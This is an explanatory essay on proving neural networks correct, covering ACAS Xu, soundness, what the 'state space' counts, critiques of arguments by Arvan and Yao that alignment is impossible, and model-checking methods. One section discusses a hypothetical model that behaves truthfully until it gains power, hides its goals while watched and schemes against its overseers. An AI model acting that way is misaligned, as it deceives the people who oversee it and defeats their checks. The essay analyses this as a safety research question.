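# State-Space Size and the Verification of Neural Networks

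## What verification asks, and what can be counted

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, with a computer, that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input of a stated kind. It grew out of program verification, the practice of proving software correct. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces that practice to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. Turing proved a small fact about each instruction and combined these facts into a proof about the whole routine.

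A neural network can receive an astronomical number of different inputs, and some writers conclude from this number alone that no one can verify or interpret the network. This is the argument from size, and judging it requires knowing what a verifier has to prove and exactly what the number counts.

### A network small enough to describe

The field's standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a family of collision-avoidance systems. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed scores for these advisories in advance, over a grid of possible encounters, and stored them in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which was too large for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*,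 Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space. The networks remain a proposal. According to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, the logic used in operation is still stored in certified tables.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the networks famous among verification researchers. There are 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each returns five scores, one per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

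The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each between its inputs and outputs. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called a bias to get a value z. It passes on max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards.

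A much smaller ReLU network shows the behaviour. It has one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. When x is positive, only the first neuron is on and the output is x. When x is negative, only the second is on and the output is −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x, using one straight line for each arrangement of on and off neurons. In larger ReLU networks too, the output is a linear formula in the inputs wherever the list of on and off neurons, called the activation pattern, stays constant.

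### Specifications and counterexamples

A specification states precisely what a system must do, and for which inputs. Albarghouthi splits it into a precondition, which picks out the inputs, and a postcondition, which the outputs must meet. Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for ACAS Xu. The precondition of one is that the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The postcondition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. This is meant to express that a slow, distant intruder should cause no alarm, but it does so only partly, because another advisory could still have a lower score.

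Many specifications instead concern robustness, requiring that every input within a small distance of one chosen input receive the same advisory or label.

For many tasks, nobody can write down everything the network should do. Albarghouthi considers it unrealistic to fully define tasks such as recognising cats or translating English, and proposes specifying particular desirable properties instead. A proof then covers only the properties specified. Finding those properties takes expertise, and Albarghouthi agrees with researchers who think specifying is harder than verifying.

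Verification means proving that a specification holds for every input it covers, or finding a counterexample, an input that breaks it. In a toy example from Albarghouthi, x + 1 must be at most 1 for every x up to 0.1. The specification fails because x = 0.1 gives 1.1. One counterexample is enough to show that a network violates its specification, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. But it doesn't show whether the network or the specification is wrong. For example, Katz and colleagues found that one of their properties failed on 35 networks, and later judged the behaviour acceptable.

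In practice, verification tools look for a violation of the specification. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact meaning to the query language that most of these tools share. A query contains a list of assertions, and the tool checks whether any input to the given networks makes them all true. The user writes assertions that describe a violation, so if no input satisfies them, the specification holds everywhere it applies.

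### What makes a verifier trustworthy

A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification. *SoundnessBench* (2024) states this as the requirement that no counterexample exists whenever the verifier reports success. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it handles. The two properties are independent. For example, a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless, because it would never settle anything. Less extreme verifiers that are sound but incomplete are common. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains that an incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true specification, but any proof it does find holds.

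A wrong answer is much worse than no answer, and the field's annual competition is scored accordingly. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a correct verdict earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing, and an incorrect verdict lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply a valid counterexample.

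Soundness also depends on which arithmetic the proof assumes. Deployed networks compute with rounded numbers, but many verifiers treat them as functions of exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues regard such analyses as potentially unsound, and their standard permits them only when the query specifies real arithmetic. The difference can matter in practice. For example, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) includes a deployment in which a network's predicted class changes because of the environment it runs in.

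An examiner with black-box access to a network can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can also read the weights and the code. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, treats each network as a black box. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a specification holds if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider than the range found. Simulation has the same limitation, and Julian and colleagues, after running 10 million simulated encounters, still wrote that it could not guarantee correct behaviour in all possible states.

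The definitions so far treat a single run from input to output, but a collision-avoidance system runs repeatedly, and its last advisory affects the next one. The basic tool for repeated processes is the invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds in every state the process can reach. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step is always even. Two checks prove this (0 is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number), even though the counter can run forever. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, cersyve, applies the idea to control systems. The verifier must show, for all states in a bounded region, that a safety certificate rules out forbidden states and that the system never leaves the set of states the certificate marks as safe.

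### Four different counts

"The state space" of a neural network can mean at least four different collections, though writers discussing its size often refer to it as if there were only one.

An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input. If each is a 32-bit number, there are 2^160 possible inputs, or about 10^48. Some make no physical sense, such as those with an angle of a million radians, but the number of realistic inputs is still enormous. Many verifiers instead assume that the inputs are real numbers, in which case there are infinitely many.

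**Activation patterns.** Each of ACAS Xu's 300 neurons can be on or off, which gives 2^300 possible patterns, about 2 × 10^90. Most of them never occur. In the two-neuron network above, for example, the neurons can never both be on, because x would have to be positive and negative at once. In ACAS Xu, each combination of 32-bit input values produces exactly one pattern. There are 2^160 such combinations, so at most 2^160 patterns can occur, fewer than one in 10^42 of the total.

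The real number is probably far lower still. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the regions of input space on which the activation pattern stays constant. For a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, d inputs and random weights, the number of regions is close to n^d/d!. With 300 neurons and 5 inputs, that is about 2 × 10^10. They proved an upper bound of similar form on the average number for deeper networks with random weights, and in their experiments the count changed little during training. For ACAS Xu, the figure of 2 × 10^10 is an estimate and not a guarantee, since particular weights can produce many more regions than the average.

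**Settings of the parameters.** Six layers of 50 neurons, with five inputs and five outputs, require 13,305 weights and biases. At 32 bits each, they allow about 10^128,000 settings. This number is far larger than the other two, but it counts every network that could be built on this plan, and each ACAS Xu network is only one of them.

**Functions the architecture could compute.** The architecture is the number of layers and neurons and how they connect, without the weights. Different settings of the weights often give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output, apart from rounding. Such swaps alone give a typical function of this architecture about 10^387 different settings. Hanin and Rolnick also distinguish the functions an architecture can express from those it has a real chance of learning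 by the usual training method, and argue that the learnable ones are much simpler by some measures. Albarghouthi cites a well-known theorem that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function, but this does not establish what any particular network does.

### All inputs, one network

Checking all 10^48 inputs one by one would take more than 10^31 years at a billion inputs per second. Checking every case is practical when there are few enough of them. Each of the five ACAS Xu tables covers nearly 90 million states, and Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 percent of the states marked clear of conflict, but on only 57 to 70 percent of those where the tables advise a turn. (The networks may have been trained on a different version of the table, since Julian and colleagues describe one with 120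 million points in all.) The comparison covers every grid point but not the inputs between them, for which the network also returns scores.

Proving a statement about all inputs does not require listing them. The two-neuron network adds two numbers, neither of which can be negative, so its output is never negative. This argument covers infinitely many values of x. It settles only one question about the outputs, whereas a complete list would give the output for every input, but verification requires only the answer to that question. The number of inputs does not determine whether a proof of manageable length exists for a given network and specification. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

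The word "all" in a specification refers to inputs, not parameters. The verifier receives one network, whose 13,305 parameters are known, and has to show that this network meets the postcondition whenever an input meets the precondition. It does not have to show the same for the other 10^128,000 parameter settings. That would be impossible, because some of those settings certainly violate any specification worth writing. The verifier also does not have to predict which function training will find, because training is over before verification begins. A proof therefore applies only to the network it was made for. The 45 ACAS Xu networks share one architecture, but a property meant for all of them needs 45 proofs. If engineers retrain a network to repair a fault, the weights change and the old proof no longer applies.

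## The claim that neural networks are too large to verify

Written out in full, the argument from size has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A neural network can receive an astronomical number of different inputs.
2. Verifying the network means establishing that a specification holds for every input it covers, and useful specifications cover astronomically many.
3. Establishing that something holds in every case requires examining each case.
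4. Nobody can examine an astronomical number of cases.
5. Therefore nobody can verify the network.

The conclusion would follow if all four premises were true, but premise 3 is false. The proof that the two-neuron absolute-value network never gives a negative output does not involve checking any individual value of x. The other three premises are true. Premise 1 holds even for an ACAS Xu network, which has only five inputs but accepts about 10^48 combinations of values. Premise 2 follows from the definition of verification, and premise 4 is arithmetic.

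Premise 3 does hold for an examiner who has black-box access and knows nothing else about the system, because any untried input might be the one that fails. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) makes only this restricted claim. It proposes to judge whether an AI system understands a subject by scoring its answers to questions, and acknowledges that every subject of interest contains too many questions for anyone to check the result with certainty. The argument from size extends this conclusion from questioning to every method.

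### Arvan's comparison with chess

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, made a version of the argument in a Scientific American opinion essay, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). The essay popularises a peer-reviewed paper that Arvan published in the journal AI & Society. It is about the alignment of large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Arvan calls alignment, meaning getting the models to act in accordance with human values, "a fool's errand".

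Arvan writes that "the basic issue is one of scale" and starts with chess, which has a board of only 64 squares. The essay gives 10^40 legal moves and between 10^111 and 10^123 possible moves in total, though figures of this size normally count positions and whole games. ChatGPT is far more complex, with around 100 billion neurons and 1.75 trillion parameters by Arvan's estimate. Users can type anything, and the model can end up in any number of situations. Arvan concludes that an LLM could learn a practically infinite variety of functions, and that researchers would need to know how the model behaves in an "uncountably large" number of future conditions.

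Strictly, both numbers are finite. An LLM reads a limited length of text, built from a fixed vocabulary, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. If each of 1.75 trillion parameters takes up 16 bits, there are about 10^(8.4 trillion) possible settings, each of which computes one function. This correction makes no practical difference, since nobody could list that many settings either. More seriously, the essay switches between counting the functions an architecture could learn and counting the prompts and situations one trained model could meet, and only the second count is relevant to the examiner's task.

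Even that number does not rule out verification, because some properties of chess can be proved for every position without checking each one. If the columns and rows of the board are each numbered from 1 to 8, the column and row numbers of a dark square have an even sum, and those of a light square have an odd sum. A bishop moves diagonally, so a move of k squares changes both numbers by k, each either up or down. The sum therefore rises by 2k, falls by 2k or stays the same, and an even sum remains even. A bishop that starts on a dark square therefore stays on dark squares in every possible game.

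The colour of the bishop's square is an invariant, and proving this for all the positions in Arvan's figures doesn't require examining any of them. The same short proof would work on a board with a million squares along each side. One practical consequence is that a dark-squared bishop can never capture a pawn on a light square.

Nobody has worked out whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess, partly because there are so many possible games. There is a short reason, based on the rules, why a bishop stays on squares of one colour, but no one knows of a short reason for the result of perfect play. Neural networks may be similar, meeting one specification for a reason that fits into a manageable proof and another for no reason much shorter than a list of cases. So the bishop example refutes premise 3, but it does not show that anyone can verify an LLM. People kept the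 rules of chess simple when they wrote them, but nothing in ordinary training pushes an LLM's weights towards a form that makes proofs short.

### A stronger argument, which needs no large numbers

Arvan's essay also contains a better argument, which compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Before that moment the two functions give the same answers, so no record of the model's behaviour up to then can show which one it has learned. The date has now passed, but the argument works equally well with any later date.

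The paper in AI & Society makes the same point with older philosophical puzzles. One is Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which uses his invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

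Saul Kripke's version, drawn from Wittgenstein, concerns arithmetic. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their past sums all fit addition, but they also fit an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, quus gives 5 instead of 125. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the example to language models, arguing that a finite set of past uses cannot capture what "plus" means, because infinitely many quus-like rules also fit them.

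None of this depends on size. Suppose a box has one button and one lamp, and the lamp has lit on each of the first thousand presses. The box might light the lamp on every press, or only on those thousand. Even though pressing the button is the only thing a user can do, the past results don't establish whether the lamp will light on the next press.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) defines two hypotheses about a model as equivalent under a test if they predict the same distribution of observable results. If a model can detect signs of testing, good results show only that it belongs to a class of models that behave well under those tests, some of which may behave badly elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro concludes that narrowing the class further requires information beyond inputs and outputs, but that behavioural tests remain useful for finding failures.

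What counts as the simpler hypothesis depends on the vocabulary, which makes it difficult to justify choosing "tell the truth" over "tell the truth until a certain date" on grounds of simplicity. Goodman designed his riddle to raise this difficulty. For someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" is the word that needs a date in its definition. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) argues that the complexity of a model's assumptions has to be characterised together with what scientists can measure directly, which limits the freedom to choose a convenient vocabulary.

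Even if that solves the riddle for emeralds, it may not solve it for LLMs. We have no reason to expect emeralds to change colour on a particular date, but a model with goals its developers would reject has a reason to behave well while they are watching. Arvan argues that the best strategy for such a model is to hide its goals. This gives us some reason to take seriously the hypothesis that good behaviour will stop later. *Returning to ARC*, a post about alignment research, raises a similar practical worry. It argues that developers have only crude tools for controlling how models generalise from training, and that no arrangement of behavioural training can penalise scheming, in which a model plays along to gain power later.

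Arvan goes further in the AI & Society paper, concluding that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment because far more misaligned functions than aligned ones fit any body of evidence. This argument is weaker because it treats a count of functions as a probability, which would be right only if every function were about equally likely. The same reasoning would make it almost certain that gravity will fail next year, since gravity continues under one theory and stops at some moment in the year under endless others.

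The claim that finite evidence never supports any prediction would also undermine Arvan's own proposal, which is to control AI systems as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. Deterrence works only if an agent's past responses to incentives are some guide to its future ones. The argument still supports a weaker but important conclusion, that good behaviour so far does not prove good behaviour later.

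### What reading the weights could settle

If someone opens the box with the lamp and finds a battery, a switch and a bulb, with nothing that could count presses, they can rule out that its design follows the rule "light up only a thousand times". The thousand presses alone could not rule this out. The battery may still run down, but that is a hardware fault.

A neural network's weights fix its output for every possible prompt or, where the system picks its words partly at random, the probability of every output. Arvan's two functions differ on some inputs, so a model with fixed weights cannot compute both. Information about the date, or about whether the model has gained power, can reach it only through its input, and a specification can cover every input that might contain such information. Arvan's claim that "no research can ascertain" which function a model has learned is therefore too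 strong as a claim about what is possible in principle, though it holds for research that only observes behaviour.

Arvan anticipates an appeal to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a network performs from its internal parts, and replies that its evidence, too, comes from a "tiny subset" of the situations a model can be in. This is a fair description of much of the field, where researchers often run a model on sample prompts and record which neurons respond. But anyone who has the model's file has all of its weights, not just a sample of them. The AI & Society paper answers that LLMs are so complex that researchers must rely largely on observation anyway. Size does matter here, because it makes reasoning from the weights difficult in practice, and the disagreement is about whether that obstacle is permanent.

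*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) grants that someone could in principle write down an LLM as one giant mathematical function, but considers such a description useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a specific context. Researchers have got further with small models. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), they trained a small transformer (the type of network used in LLMs) on a logic problem called 2-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a formula made of two-part clauses. They found that the early layers break the formula into clauses and the later ones try out the possible assignments. The paper also sets out axioms that such an account should satisfy, including that each step should approximate what the matching part of the network computes, which is a weaker standard than a proof about every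 input.

Nobody has done the equivalent for a whole LLM. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, describes these models' internal decision-making as still "largely opaque". Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, thinks current approaches are unlikely to yield highly reliable safety checks for superintelligent systems. The methods make errors, researchers have no known right answers to check their results against, and it is hard to show that deception is absent. Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

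Arvan's essay does not appear to have drawn a detailed published reply, but *You Are What You Eat* (2025) answers the more general claim that understanding these systems is intractable. It points to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. Arvan dismisses the best-known result of this kind, in which the AI company Anthropic isolated millions of concepts in one of its models. *You Are What You Eat* takes such results to show that some interpretation is possible, but accepts that the amount needed for safety may be out of reach. This seems right, because a catalogue of features refutes the view that nothing inside an LLM is intelligible but doesn't prove how the model will behave.

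### Yao's count of safe functions

Arvan argues mainly from philosophy, while *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, June 2025) offers theorems. It presents five "pillars of impossibility" and also seems to have received no detailed published reply. One pillar, that checking safety is coNP-complete, concerns the hardest instances of a problem and raises separate issues. Yao uses two other results, one combinatorial and one geometric, to argue that safe systems are vanishingly rare among possible systems.

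Yao introduces the Enumeration Paradox before these theorems. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for behaving well in the world, but that teaching a rule takes comprehensive examples, which developers could not produce without that list. This applies premise 3 to learning by assuming that a learner must see every case to get every case right. Learning is useful because networks often get unseen cases right. The argument is still right about specifications, since nobody can prove that a system obeys a rule that nobody has stated.

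The combinatorial theorem concerns Boolean functions, which take a string of m bits and return 0 or 1. There are 2^m such strings, and a function can return either value for each of them, so there are 2^(2^m) functions. For two bits this gives 16, for four bits 65,536, and for ten bits about 10^308. Yao says that the fraction of safe functions can be as small as 2^(−2^m), or one in 10^308 for ten bits. (Yao elsewhere defines m as a number of input strings rather than a number of bits, which would give only 2^m functions.)

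The proof gets this fraction by assuming that exactly one function is safe, such as the one that always returns 0. Any system that returns 1 on any input then counts as unsafe. Suppose instead that returning 1 is dangerous for only one input. A safe function must return 0 on that input and may return anything on the others, so half of all Boolean functions are safe, whether m is 2 or 2,000. In general, if the specification fixes the output on k inputs, the safe fraction is 2^(−k).

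| Inputs on which the function must return 0 | Safe fraction, 4-bit functions | Safe fraction, 10-bit functions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Five | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 |
| Half of all inputs | 1 in 256 | about 1 in 10^154 |
| All inputs | 1 in 65,536 | about 1 in 10^308 |

The fraction depends on how strict the specification is. Realistic specifications often constrain a great many inputs, as in the third row, so Yao could fairly answer that safe functions will usually be rare, even without assuming that only one is safe.

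But rare functions can be easy to build and verify. The requirement that the output be 0 whenever the first bit is 1 constrains half of all inputs, and only about one 10-bit function in 10^154 meets it. Yet an engineer can make any function meet it by adding a filter that returns 0 if the first bit is 1 and otherwise returns the function's output. The result meets the requirement for every input, and the proof takes one sentence. Similarly, people write correct programs of all kinds, even though such programs are a tiny fraction of all possible programs.

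### The measure-zero theorem

Yao's geometric theorem concerns a network's parameters, which are its weights and biases. Each setting of them is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. According to the theorem, the robustly safe settings of a ReLU network have Lebesgue measure zero in this space. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line on a sheet of paper, for example, has measure zero because it has no area, so a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting it. Yao infers that finding a safe setting by sampling would be hopeless, and estimates that a network with a million parameters would require around 2^1,000,000 samples.

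A model with two parameters is enough to test the theorem. Let f(x) = wx + b, where 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and call a setting of w and b safe if f(x) stays below 1 for every such x. The graph of f is a straight line, so its highest point is at one of the two ends, where f(0) = b and f(1) = w + b. A setting is therefore safe exactly when b < 1 and w + b < 1.

The settings that meet both conditions form a wedge of the plane with infinite area. Changing either or both numbers by less than 0.5 from w = 0, b = 0 keeps the setting safe. These safe settings form a square of area 1, so the safe set does not have measure zero. A requirement similar to Yao's robustness condition, that the output stay below 1 even when x is up to 0.1 outside the interval, narrows the wedge slightly but leaves its area infinite.

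The example also works with a ReLU and with x unbounded. The network w·max(0, x) + b stays below 1 for every real x whenever w is at most 0 and b is less than 1, and these pairs (w, b) fill a quarter of the plane.

The mistake is in the last step of Yao's proof. Yao starts from a safe setting with some margin to spare, notes that some change to the weights reduces the margin, and concludes that unsafe settings exist arbitrarily close by. But a small enough change reduces the margin only slightly, so the setting stays safe. Starting from w = 0, b = 0, for example, if only b changes, it has to rise to 1 before the model becomes unsafe. Yao states in the proof that the margin varies continuously with the weights. This contradicts the theorem, because it implies that any setting with margin to spare is surrounded by a region of safe settings.

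The theorem would be true of some specifications. If "safe" meant that f(x) equals exactly 0.5 for every x, only the setting w = 0, b = 0.5 would qualify, and that single point has zero area in the plane of possible settings. Specifications for real systems usually set limits rather than exact values. For example, the ACAS Xu property for a distant intruder requires a score of at most 1,500.

Yao's own experiment also conflicts with the theorem. Yao sampled 50,000 linear policies at random and estimated how likely each was to cause harm. For 186 of them (0.372 percent), the estimate fell below the safety threshold of 0.01. Yao presents this result as support for the theorem, but random draws from a continuous distribution should practically never land in a set of measure zero. At this rate, random sampling would find a policy below the threshold about once in 270 tries.

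Yao claims that measure zero carries over from perfect safety to every positive level of tolerated error, such as a 1 percent chance of harm. The proof treats the policies that meet a looser limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, but the reverse is true, since every policy with an error of at most 0.001 also has an error of at most 0.01. The looser set can therefore have positive measure even when the stricter set has measure zero.

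### Why training is not a random draw

Both theorems compare safe systems with all possible systems. Even a correct count would show how likely training is to produce a safe system only if training picked a function or a setting at random. Training starts from random parameters, but it then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's error on examples.

Training a network is very different from drawing a function at random. The function that takes 10 bits and returns the first is one of about 10^308 functions from 10 bits to one bit, so a uniform random draw would never find it, yet a small network can easily learn it from examples. If the rarity of safe functions ruled out safe networks, it would also rule out networks that recognise handwritten digits or translate English. Hanin and Rolnick make the same point when they distinguish what an architecture can express from what it has a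 real chance of learning.

Yao has a theorem that a typical training path never meets the safe set, but it relies on the axiom that this set is extremely thin, with a dimension more than one below that of the parameter space. The axiom is false in the two-parameter example, because the safe wedge has the full two dimensions. Suppose training starts at the unsafe setting w = 0, b = 2 and reduces the average squared output over the interval. With small enough steps, it heads for w = 0, b = 0 and enters the wedge on the way.

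Training reaches safe settings in that example because the quantity being reduced happens to favour them. Training to reduce a different quantity could lead out of the wedge just as reliably. Yao argues that this is what usually happens, because capability rewards broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions, but supports the claim with a short verbal sketch rather than a derivation. Whether training leads to safe behaviour depends on what it rewards and on how the network generalises from its examples to new inputs, and neither can be determined by counting the possible functions.

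## How hardware and software with astronomically many states are verified

Chip designers faced astronomically many states decades before anyone tried to verify a neural network. A chip's state is the full list of values in its memory cells at one moment. Each extra one-bit cell doubles the number of possible states, so a circuit with only 100 cells has 2^100, or about 10^30. The methods engineers developed to verify such circuits are the best evidence on whether a large number of states rules out a proof.

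### State explosion

One of these methods, model checking, dates from the early 1980s. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla proposed it at about the same time as Queille and Sifakis in Grenoble, as Clarke recalls in *Model Checking*, a talk looking back on 27 years of work. A model checker takes a description of a system that moves from state to state and a specification of how the system may behave over time, for example that two trains never enter the same stretch of track. If the system violates the specification, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that ends in the violation.

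The early tools searched the states explicitly, one at a time. A tool starts a list with the system's initial states. It takes a state from the list, works out every state that could come next, checks the new ones against the specification and adds them to the list. When no state on the list leads to a new one, the tool has examined every state the system can reach. Premise 3 of the argument from size, that a proof about every case requires examining each case, is true of this method.

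The method runs out of memory quickly. Ten components with ten states each have 10^10 combinations, and every further component multiplies the total by ten. This growth is called the state explosion problem. Data also causes it. A thousand stored 32-bit numbers can take about 10^9,633 combinations of values. Burch, Clarke and colleagues reported in *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992) that published explicit searches had handled at most 10^8 reachable states.

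Some of the state explosion comes from checking equivalent orders of events separately. If ten components each perform one independent action, the actions can occur in 3,628,800 different orders, all with the same final result. Several research groups wrote checkers that follow only one of these equivalent orders. This doesn't help with circuits whose parts all update together on each clock tick, because they have no alternative orders to discard.

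### Describing a set without listing it

Burch and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled *10^20 States and Beyond*, handled that many states by storing a description of a set of states instead of a list of its members. For example, the set of even 64-bit numbers has 2^63 members, about 9 × 10^18, but it can be described by the single condition that the last bit is 0.

Burch and colleagues wrote their descriptions as binary decision diagrams, a compressed kind of flowchart for Boolean functions. The ordered form they used comes from Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*. They illustrate it with the formula "(a and b) or (c and d)". The flowchart tests a first. If a is 1, it tests b, and if b is also 1, the formula is true. If either a or b is 0, it tests c, then d if c is 1, and the formula is true only if c and d are both 1.

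A full table for this formula has 16 rows, but the diagram has only four tests, called nodes, because every route on which a and b are not both 1 leads to the same test of c. The saving grows with the formula. If 32 such pairs are joined by "or", the table has 2^64 rows and the diagram has 64 nodes.

The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the tests. If the diagram for the 32 pairs tested the first member of every pair before the second member of any, it would need a separate route for each of the 2^32 combinations of first members, and more than 8 billion nodes in total.

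For a fixed variable order, every Boolean function has exactly one fully merged diagram. Two circuits that compute the same function therefore give the same diagram, even if they are wired differently, and a program can compare the diagrams almost instantly.

To find the reachable states, a symbolic model checker builds one diagram for the initial states and another for the system's possible moves, each a pair of a current state and a next state. Combining the two gives one diagram of all the states reachable within one step. Combining that with the moves again covers two steps, and so on. The set can only grow, and the system is finite, so eventually a round adds no new states. The diagram then describes every reachable state, without the checker having handled them one at a time.

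Burch and colleagues tried this on a simplified processor pipeline, a circuit that starts each instruction before the previous one has finished. The circuit reads two numbers from storage cells called registers, combines them and writes the result to a register. The specification required the right result to appear in the right register after the pipeline's delay, and all other registers to stay unchanged. With four registers of 12 bits each, the circuit had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. For an 8-bit version, the diagram of possible moves had 42,000 nodes, and verification took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60, a 1980s workstation.

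As the registers got wider, the number of states grew exponentially, but the diagram grew only in proportion to the width. Burch and colleagues attribute this to the small, fixed number of signals that pass from one bit position to the next. Later refinements took symbolic model checking past 10^120 states, which is within the range that Arvan's essay gives for chess.

A search can be slow even when its final description is compact. A 64-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step reaches only even numbers, so its final diagram has one node, but a search that advances one step per round would take about 2^63 rounds to find them all. Burch and colleagues describe a way to double the number of steps covered with each round, but the diagrams this requires are often impractically large. For this counter, proving the invariant "always even" is much easier and takes two short checks.

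### Searching for a single violation

A decision diagram describes every solution of a formula, but a verifier has to know only whether a violation exists. Many tools therefore pass the question to a SAT solver, a program that looks for one assignment of 0s and 1s that makes a formula true. ("SAT" is short for satisfiability.)

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a fast new circuit always gives the same output as a simple old one. The tool gives both circuits the same inputs and adds gates that output 1 whenever the circuits' outputs differ. The solver then searches for an input that produces this 1. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the circuits agree on every input.

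The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values the guess forces, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the few guesses responsible and records a rule that forbids that combination. For example, if the input has 128 bits and setting two particular bits to 1 is enough to cause the contradiction, the new rule eliminates a quarter of all possible inputs, or about 8.5 × 10^37.

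The same solvers can check systems that run over time. The tool writes out the system's rules once for each of, say, 20 steps and searches for a sequence of 20 steps that contains a violation. If it finds none, violations are ruled out only for those 20 steps. To cover every step, the tool can instead check whether any state that satisfies a proposed invariant has a next state that breaks it. Finding a suitable invariant is hard, since a property can be true of every reachable state and still fail this check because of states that the system never reaches.

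### Adding two 64-bit numbers

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at 10^12 per second would take about 10^19 years. A proof that the simplest design is correct takes eight cases and a few lines of algebra.

That design, the ripple-carry adder, works like addition on paper. It is a chain of 64 identical parts called full adders, one for each bit position. Each full adder takes a bit a from one number, a bit b from the other, and a carry c from the position to its right. Its sum output is 1 when an odd number of these three bits are 1, and its carry output is 1 when at least two of them are. A full adder is correct if a + b + c = 2·carry + sum for every combination of input bits, and there are only eight combinations to check.

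| a | b | c | a + b + c | carry | sum | 2·carry + sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Induction extends the result to the whole chain. Let A and B be the numbers formed by the lowest k bits of the two inputs, S the number formed by the lowest k bits of the output, and c the carry into the next position. Suppose the circuit is correct for these k bits, meaning A + B = 2^k·c + S. The next position adds input bits a and b, each worth 2^k, which makes the total 2^k·(a + b + c) + S. By the table, this equals 2^k·(2·carry + sum) + S, or 2^(k+1)·carry + (2^k·sum + S). Since 2^k·sum + S is the number formed by the lowest k + 1 output bits, the circuit is also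 correct for k + 1 bits. The statement holds for k = 0, when every term is zero, and 64 repetitions of the step cover the whole adder.

The argument doesn't depend on the number 64. The same proof works for a chain of any length, so it covers infinitely many adders, each with its own set of inputs. Mathematicians routinely use finite proofs to cover infinitely many cases. For example, the Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros of a function, but the proof released in November 2026 has 17 million lines, written in the proof language Lean. Several independent programs checked it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct.

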